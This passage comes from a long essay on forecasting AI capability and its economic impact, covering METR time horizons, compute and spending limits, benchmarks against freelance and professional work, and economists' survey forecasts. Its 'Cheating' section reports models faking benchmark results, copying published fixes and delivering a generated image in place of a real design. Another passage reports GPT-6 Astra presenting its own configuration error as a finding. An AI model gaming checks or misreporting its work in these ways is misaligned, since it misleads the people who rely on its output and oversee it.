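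The cost per job might fall only because chips got cheaper, so it is a poor measure of how capable AI is. This hardly matters for an economic forecast, since cheaper AI workers have much the same effect whatever made them cheaper. A more serious drawback is that the measure has no finite value for jobs AI can't do. The average cost of the jobs it can do could fall every year without any progress on the weak links.

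## How far a few years of progress can be projected

A forecaster who trusts the scores still has to choose which curve to fit to them and how far to extend it. METR's series starts in 2019, so even a 25-year forecast covers more than three times as many years as the data.

### Eight curves through the same points

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2. The slowest curve was a single straight line, which for the time horizon means exponential growth in hours. Others bent upwards, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date.

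A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past record, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data left out of the fit. It fitted the curve to the scores of early models, predicted the scores of models released over the next six months, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the test.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line was the best predictor. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, and AI companies have not focused on that setting in recent training.

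The speed-up on the first three measures is well supported, but its shape is uncertain. Several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the best one, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Six months is too short to tell the curves apart. For example, suppose the time horizon is doubling every 131 days, or 2.8 times a year. A hyperbola that starts at that pace and reaches infinity in ten years would be only 5% ahead of steady doubling after six months, far less than the error in any single estimate. After five years, steady doubling would give 14 doublings and the hyperbola 28.

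### Where a ceiling would show

None of the eight curves has a ceiling, although progress in many technologies follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears its limit. METR does not fit a logistic curve to the time horizon, partly because growth has shown no sign of slowing and partly because, with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

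On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose the horizon began by doubling every 131 days and now stands at 16 hours. If the ceiling is 1,600 hours, growth has slowed by 1%, to a doubling every 132 days. If it is 160 hours, growth has slowed by 10%, to a doubling every 146 days. METR's estimates are far too rough to distinguish between these rates. Yet under the lower ceiling, AI would never complete even half of the tasks that take a person much more than a month, while under the higher one it would eventually complete half of those that take most of a year. So the lack of a visible slowdown rules out only a ceiling very close to today's level.

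### Forecast errors in other technologies

Other technologies have longer records, which show how well this kind of extrapolation usually works. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for technologies as different as transistors, beer and polystyrene. For many past dates, they projected costs forward using the average yearly change over the preceding few years, then compared the projections with actual costs up to 20 years later. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies.

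In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year delays everything after it. If the typical size of one year's shock is 1, the variance of a forecast *τ* years ahead, made from *m* yearly changes, is roughly

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from *τ* future shocks, each with a variance of 1. The second comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope is an average of *m* noisy changes, so its variance is 1/*m*. Extending the line for *τ* years multiplies the slope error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². The typical forecast error is the square root of the two terms' sum.

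| Years ahead | Typical error with 7 yearly changes | Typical error with 50 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 39 | 17 |

METR's series contains about seven yearly changes. A 25-year forecast from that much data has an error about 11 times one year's noise, or 13 times after correcting for having to estimate the noise from so few points. Nearly four fifths of the forecast's variance comes from uncertainty about the slope. With fifty years of data, that share falls to a third.

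The cost of solar modules, for example, has fallen by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of about 15%. If that trend continues for 25 years, the cost will fall 12-fold. A forecast based on seven years of data would typically be off by a factor of five, so a fall of anywhere from 2.5-fold to 60-fold would be unsurprising. With fifty years of data, the typical error would be a factor of 2.5.

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with yearly noise of roughly three quarters of the yearly improvement. If AI is similar and the time horizon keeps doubling every 196 days, the forecast for 25 years from now is 47 doublings, give or take 15. No technology in the sample improved that fast, so this is only an illustration. But even the low end of that range, 32 doublings from 16 hours, would mean tasks that take a person tens of millions of years. If the trend lasts, ordinary noise around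 it would hardly stop AI from passing any threshold that matters to the economy, so the main risk to the forecast is that the trend ends.

Farmer and Lafond's study shows how far improving technologies stray from their trends, but it provides little evidence about how often improvement stops. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the start of each record could not have known which technologies to drop.

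The tests also showed squared errors about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, so the typical error is about 40% larger than in the table. The errors are larger because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. More than 11 years ahead, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to 16, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. For AI, that is a reason to prefer METR's doubling time of 196 days since 2019 to the 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI's comparison supports using the more recent rate, because the arrival of reasoning models looks like a real break in the trend. The recent rate is probably the better guide to the next year or two, and the longer-term rate is probably better for anything after that.

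### Forecasts made during the boom

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing power Davidson used in 2021, now works at METR. In January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied just under 20 hours, and she added a little in case the recent speed-up was real.

Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She did not take the number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She raised her end-of-year forecast to more than 100 hours.

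METR's old tasks cannot measure horizons that long, so neither forecast can be scored properly. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from 12 hours in February, it would reach nearly 70 hours by the end of December, well above her original range. Todd used index scores to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models then available, which is above her first median and far below her second. If 70 hours is right, the January forecast was too low by a factor of three, which at this pace means its timing was off by less than seven months.

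Forecasts of spending have been too low as well. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow back to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up so much of companies' computing power that it could no longer grow faster than the rest. Through August the ECI showed no slowdown of that size, though the prediction has another year to run. Forecasts have sometimes been too high as well as too low. OpenAI's agents, for example, improved more slowly this autumn than *AI 2027* implied.

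These forecasts looked months ahead and were made during a boom, and a good record over months is weak evidence about forecasts over decades. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a much longer forecast. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, generalised this into a law of accelerating progress, and extended the law to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

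### How long the inputs can keep growing

Adams had a trend but no account of what drove it. AI forecasters have an advantage because they know that capability has risen along with computing power. But extrapolating from an input instead of from time does not necessarily improve a forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up to Farmer and Lafond's study, compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product firms had made so far. The two mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. An input is more useful when there is reason to expect its growth to change, as there is for computing power.

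Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, examined how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Since the horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute's growth rate would also halve the horizon's.

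They then applied OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI with an 80% chance would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slower period.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods and differ mainly in training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, with some flattening at the top, but two families are not much evidence. The model also excludes research feedback by assuming that experiments rather than the supply of researchers limit progress. It fits the last two years badly because growth in the horizon sped up while growth in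 compute did not.

Almost everyone expects compute to matter, but its recent growth depends on several things that cannot last. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. However, Epoch AI reported in October that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than chip production because they have taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's working AI chips at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production.

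Chip production is limited by money. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. To keep compute growing fourfold a year, companies would have to more than double that spending annually, even though chips are getting cheaper. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year would exceed today's entire world output by 2034. Epoch AI concludes that growth at this pace is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. The argument from the trend is therefore partly circular, because beyond the next few years the trend in compute can continue only if the transformation it is supposed to predict has already begun.

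Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown by 23%. Epoch AI calculated that, if these trends continued, spending would exceed this cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies could keep increasing spending after that because they are still profitable and can borrow, but lenders will want to see returns. Analysts expect spending to level off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Their forecasts for 2026 were far off, so their date for this plateau is not very reliable.

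Construction takes longer as projects grow. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of waiting, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to 2035. Growth in OpenAI's compute spending has not slowed yet. Spending was growing 2.2-fold a year at the time of that analysis, and the company planned to triple it in 2026.

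Projects under way or planned could sustain the growth for the next year or so. According to figures from Epoch AI, the largest site planned for January 2028 would have nearly five times the computing power of the largest one operating in May 2026. The electrical capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Power becomes a bigger problem after 2030, when Epoch AI expects leading training runs to need more power than the largest power stations generate.

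Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue until 2030. Of these inputs, data may be the one for which it is hardest to predict when limits will be reached. Human-written text is finite, but reinforcement learning lets models produce their own training data. This works best where a computer can check the answers, so a data shortage might slow progress in law or management long before it slowed progress in mathematics.

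The known inputs can therefore support something like the present trend for perhaps three to five years. Progress could slow after that without stopping. Epoch AI points out that companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips, the chips still improve, and researchers can still find better methods.

### New methods

Reasoning training, the best recent example of a better method, more than doubled the pace of ECI gains without a matching acceleration in compute. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that after two years, doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven gives AI a time horizon about ten times longer, with no faster growth in compute costs.

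The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a general theory on this kind of event. According to Fisher and Severini, he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that new technologies build on old ones, so a "cascade of S-curves" produces exponential growth overall. If he is right, a ceiling on today's language models would matter little, because another method would take over before or soon after they reached it.

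The theory describes computing hardware well, but it doesn't explain why the next method should arrive on time. In energy, a new technology restarted progress only after a gap longer than the whole period of this forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has moved up and down over 150 years with no long-term trend, while the price of solar modules fell by a factor of more than 2,000 between 1956 and 2013. AI research has far more people and money behind it than energy research had in 1880, so a gap that long seems unlikely. However, one restart in seven years of data is too little to estimate how often restarts happen.

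### Does the slope matter over a century?

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* argues that the exact trend hardly matters, because progress would still be explosive even if it slowed by a factor of five. It compares this to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people who extrapolated the growth in cases did better than those who pointed to how few cases there were. But nobody knows where AI's ceiling is. In an epidemic, the ceiling is roughly known because only so many people can fall ill, and a few hundred cases were far below it.

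The arithmetic behind the argument is still strong. A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times 16 hours, so getting from 16 hours to a work year would take about seven doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take under different changes in pace.

| Pace of progress | Time from 16 hours to 2,000 |
|---|---|
| One doubling every 131 days | 2.5 years |
| Five times slower from now on | 12.5 years |
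| Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last | 11.5 years |
| Each doubling takes twice as long as the last | 45 years |
| Each doubling takes three times as long as the last | About 390 years |
| The pace halves every year | Never |

If the horizon kept doubling at a constant pace, that pace would have to be 40 times slower than today's for AI to take a century to reach 2,000 hours. The fourth row is equivalent to linear growth, with the horizon gaining 16 hours every 131 days, and would still reach 2,000 hours within a century. The forecast would fail if the slowdown compounded fast enough. If the pace halved every year, all future progress would add up to four doublings, and the horizon would never exceed about 260 hours. If the pace halved every two years instead, AI would reach 2,000 hours in about six years. Today's data can't distinguish these two cases.

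A fivefold slowdown is a reasonable guess at what would happen if spending stopped rising. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, while compute grew three- to fourfold a year in the period Whitfill and colleagues studied. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is about a fifth of the second, and in their model the horizon's growth would slow by the same factor. The horizon doubled every seven months in that period. At a fifth of that pace, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 20 years, well within a century, provided chips kept improving throughout.

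All these figures treat every doubling as an equal step, which is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to do it. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, so some of the fast progress since then may have come from tasks that were longer but barely harder. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling, but nobody has data on tasks of hundreds of hours, where it could rise more slowly or more steeply.

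Cotra suspects that AI agents able to do tasks lasting a few weeks could easily move on to much longer projects. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a team can split a month-long project into parts, and few year-long projects are a single indivisible task. If long projects are mostly bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of any length by dividing them up, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could finish without understanding the whole might itself be a two-month task.

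## Whether success on tests means ability to do jobs

A 2,000-hour time horizon on METR's tasks would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a year, because most jobs are much messier than benchmark tasks. An accountant closing the month's books has to chase colleagues for receipts, remember how the company handled a similar case last year, and decide which irregularities are worth raising.

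In its original research on time horizons, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Length may be less of an obstacle than messiness. On MirrorCode, agents work alone for up to weeks to rebuild existing programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. These tasks are long, but the original program defines exactly what the new one should do. By July 2026 the best model had scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

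Software is also only one kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other fields, including mathematics contests, video understanding and self-driving cars. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. As with computer use, even large gaps would mean a delay of only a few years at the long-run pace, if longer work is harder for AI in every field.

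### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much automatic scoring leaves out. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 requested changes to two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to make each change. The agent couldn't see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and found none that the projects could have used as they were.

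Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. METR roughly estimates that a person would have needed 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time it took to do the whole job by hand. Four is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing code were usable, all four would be unusable about 6% of the time.

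METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) has a much larger sample. A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a program, and SWE-bench Verified is a popular test built from real PRs. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. A model that scores 70% on the benchmark would therefore produce code that maintainers would accept for about 35% of the tasks.

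METR doesn't present this as a fundamental limit. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. If the gap between code that passes tests and code that is usable stayed constant, the capability trend would be lower but have the same slope. The gap could widen, though, if companies keep training models mainly on tasks whose results a program can check.

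### Single work products and whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is closer to paid work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's output with a human professional's work on the same task. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as already near human parity on this kind of work, such as writing, web search and administration. OpenAI has since moved on to longer assignments in consulting, finance and design, called GDPval v2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on these than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

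Mazeika and colleagues got a very different result when they tested AI agents on entire freelance projects. Their Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects. They bought most of these from freelancers, including the client's instructions and the finished work. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

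The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8% of projects, or 38, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 failed one ring design project because the judges found flaws in the prongs, though the design looked good at first.

One reason the two benchmarks differ is that the freelance projects include architecture, animation, product design and audio production, which require specialised graphical programs that agents are still poor at operating. Another reason is that a project fails if any important part of it fails. If a project has eight independent parts and an agent does each one acceptably 80% of the time, the agent completes only 17% of projects. At 90% per part, it completes 43%. AI can therefore be very useful for most parts of a job but rarely complete all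 of it.

Other tests of professional work fall in between. The table includes two that the data company Snorkel AI lists in *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* and *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*.

| Test | Work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | Rebuilding existing programs | 56% (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with checkable results, from 55 sub-industries | 45.9% |
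| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |

The freelance score is low but has risen quickly. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded once for every 39 failures, and by July 2026 the best agent succeeded once for every five, so the odds of success improved about sevenfold. Two more improvements of that size would raise the score to 58% and then 91%. But some of the gain came from a better set-up. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. A company can add a critic only once, so the next sevenfold improvement would have to come from other changes.

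The agents are also not obviously cheaper than the freelancers. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and 38 of its 240 results were good enough to accept. If it always spent the full amount, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with $633 for a person. It often spent less, so $950 is a maximum for the AI's own costs, but that excludes paying someone to pick out the good results.

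Agents did no worse on the projects that had taken people longer. AI still fails at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, yet it finishes in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons fit this work poorly. This is a serious problem for forecasts that extend METR's chart to the whole economy, because outside software a longer horizon may not predict which work AI will be able to do next.

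*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) provides better support for extrapolation. In more than 60,000 evaluations, experienced workers judged AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. Progress was mostly continuous and broad, with few sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks, which makes the trend easier to project. However, the study covers only tasks that a language model could plausibly do.

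Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show that AI can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and relatively self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with other people, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Freelance projects are also work that a client has been able to separate from everything else and hand to a stranger. Much of what permanent employees do has never been separated in this way, and it is probably harder to automate.

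### Developers working with and without AI

Field experiments avoid some of these problems because people bring their own work. In METR's first trial, 16 experienced developers did about 16 tasks each on large open-source projects they already knew, according to a talk summary by the conference organiser AI Engineer. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. In data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

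METR's review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code suggests why. The tasks came from two of the projects in the trial. A person would have needed about 42 minutes to repair the average attempt, compared with 78 minutes to do the task from scratch, so the AI saved at most about 36 minutes. A developer who spent longer than that writing instructions, waiting and reading the code would have been faster without it.

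A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR also considers the results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

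This kind of avoidance can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 40% of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 20% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it estimated, but it can't say by how much. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers were running several agents at once, so nobody could tell exactly how long each task took.

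The 30% rise in software releases in the study of 100,000 developers is broader evidence and closer to finished output. By comparison, an 18% saving in time would let a developer do 22% more tasks. AI scores best on software, but even there the measured gains in output are a small fraction of the gains on tests. The measured effect on programmers' speed has changed direction since early 2025, however, and an experiment from that spring is no longer good evidence that AI slows experienced programmers.

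### Learning from experience

New employees are often not much use in their first month and improve as they learn how the company works. An AI that could not learn on the job would need someone to write down everything the job requires, and for many jobs nobody has ever written this down.

Epoch AI tests for this with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised it. They can take notes, and only their last playthroughs count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that three leading models were no better after 30 playthroughs than at the start. Even with a guide written by an experienced player, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives.

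That finding soon stopped holding. To measure learning, Epoch AI now compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score after only two. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have on average scored above the median person. Astra at first did well partly by exploiting a single powerful card, which the best human player had also used and Epoch AI has since banned.

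Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, have improved even faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and its successor Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in OpenAI's own, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Much of the remaining weakness was therefore in the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for its notes on each game.

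Games are still easy to learn from because they have a score and can be restarted. A manager who handles a dispute badly may not find out for a year and will never face the same dispute again. AI that can learn from that kind of feedback could take much longer to build. But this limitation is shrinking, and it would be rash to assume it will last for decades, let alone a century.

### Guessing

AI systems often answer when a good employee would admit to not knowing, and their wrong answers can look just like right ones. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK. Its accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5%, if it always fails on the same questions, and 91%, if its mistakes are random. An employer could manage the first case more easily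 because the mistakes would be predictable.

Some professional tests now penalise made-up answers heavily. A legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. This comparison between models doesn't show how quickly guessing is declining. The closest evidence of a trend comes from Narayanan's group, which found that reliability rose only five or ten points in about two years. At that pace, a 40-point gap would take 8 to 16 years to close, and probably longer, because the last few points are usually harder to gain than the first.

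Checking can also make up for guessing. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were too optimistic about their own work and that a separate critic improved the results. Over the long run, guessing therefore mostly adds the work of checking, except in jobs where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one until the damage is done.

### Cheating

When a program scores the work, an agent can sometimes raise its score without doing the task. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, models tried several times to fake a faster result, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. On Senior SWE-bench, a test of advanced programming, agents copied fixes from newer published versions of the software so consistently that Snorkel AI removed five tasks from the score. GPT-5.5 did something similar on a freelance architecture project, delivering a crude 3D model with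 an attractive picture of the finished bathroom made with an image generator.

These cases show that cheating was still happening in 2026, but not whether it is becoming rarer. METR warns that training models to score well on automatic tests could make cheating worse. Cheating is harder to deal with than guessing because the output looks right to the person or program checking it.

Companies already limit cheating by employees through audits, separation of duties and the threat of dismissal. Similar controls on AI would take human time, so cheating could hold down the gains from AI for as long as people have to do the auditing. Cheating also weakens the evidence for the forecasts, since some of the rise in any benchmark score may come from agents getting better at cheating on the test.

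### Judgement on open-ended work

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI five kinds of work that their organisation, Epoch AI, does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They judged the results by the standards they use for their own staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of their work if an employee had submitted it.

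The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

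Models have made some progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. But the newer models that Hong tested still fell short of the employee standard. A task saves little labour until the output is good enough to use, so a rise in scores from 65% to 90% could have a modest effect on the economy, and the last ten points could have a large one.

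Judgement may improve more slowly than mathematics or programming because training it requires a judge instead of an automatic check. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.3%. A model trained to get such a judge's approval would probably learn to make work that looks finished even when it isn't. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

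This is a stronger reason than the low scores to expect slow progress on open-ended work. But companies could also train AI on the decisions of human clients and editors, and they have decades to collect those decisions.

### Physical work

All of these tests concern work on a computer. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require physical labour, even local photography. Self-driving cars do physical work of a kind, but roads are much more standardised than kitchens or building sites. No test yet measures robots on a broad sample of paid jobs by whether a customer would accept the result, as the Remote Labor Index does for AI on freelance computer work. We therefore cannot tell from the capability trends how quickly AI is becoming able to do physical jobs.

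Physical work could matter more to the hundred-year forecast than any of the other limitations. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 62% of American workers are in cognitive occupations in 2026. If tasks divide in the same proportion, machines do all the cognitive ones for free, and every displaced worker moves to the remaining 38% of tasks, output could rise only about four- to sevenfold under the ceiling formula. Matching American growth since 1870 would take a 17-fold gain.

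## What forecasters expect and what the economy shows so far

Most economists expect AI to become far more capable within a few years, yet they still forecast ordinary growth. The best evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran jointly with economists from several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The survey collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), and 401 members of the American public.

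The survey took about eight hours to complete, so respondents probably thought harder than people do in an ordinary poll. But only about 3% of the invited experts finished it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than the invited economists as a whole. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this, which barely changed the main results.

### Three levels of capability

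Respondents forecast the American economy first without assuming any particular scenario, then under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Half of one-day freelance jobs | Almost all five-day freelance jobs | Better than any freelancer |
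| Research | Good literature reviews | Automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 | 2.0% a year | 2.6% a year | 3.3% a year |

AI has probably already passed the slow scenario in programming. Within months of the survey's end, an AI model had a 50% success rate on METR tasks that take people at least 16 hours, although those tasks are tidier than freelance work. Household robots are not nearly as far ahead of the scenario.

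Without any assumption about AI, the median economist expects the economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s are lower, at close to 2%. Two long-range forecasts for the late 2040s are about one percentage point lower, at 1.3% and 1.6%.

In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s is 3.5%. At that rate, the American economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than at 2.5% growth, a difference about as large as all its growth since 2016. If growth stayed at 3.5% for a century and population grew by less than 0.6% a year, income per person would rise at least 17-fold, matching the gain from 1870 to 2014. So the median economist thinks rapid AI progress could repeat the proportional gains of the electrical and computer ages in less time, but doesn't expect anything like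 explosive growth.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, no assumption | Growth in 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 80% range, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The typical member of each group thinks there is an 80% chance that growth would fall within the range in the last column. These ranges are much wider than the gaps between the groups' medians. Individual economists also differ a good deal about AI itself. A quarter gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

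### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

Two people can forecast different growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what effects the same AI would have. Cunningham concluded in an earlier analysis that forecasters mainly disagree about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues split the variance in economists' growth forecasts for the late 2020s into four parts and found that the economists mainly disagree about AI's effects.

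| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement that comes from expecting different scenarios | 0.3% |

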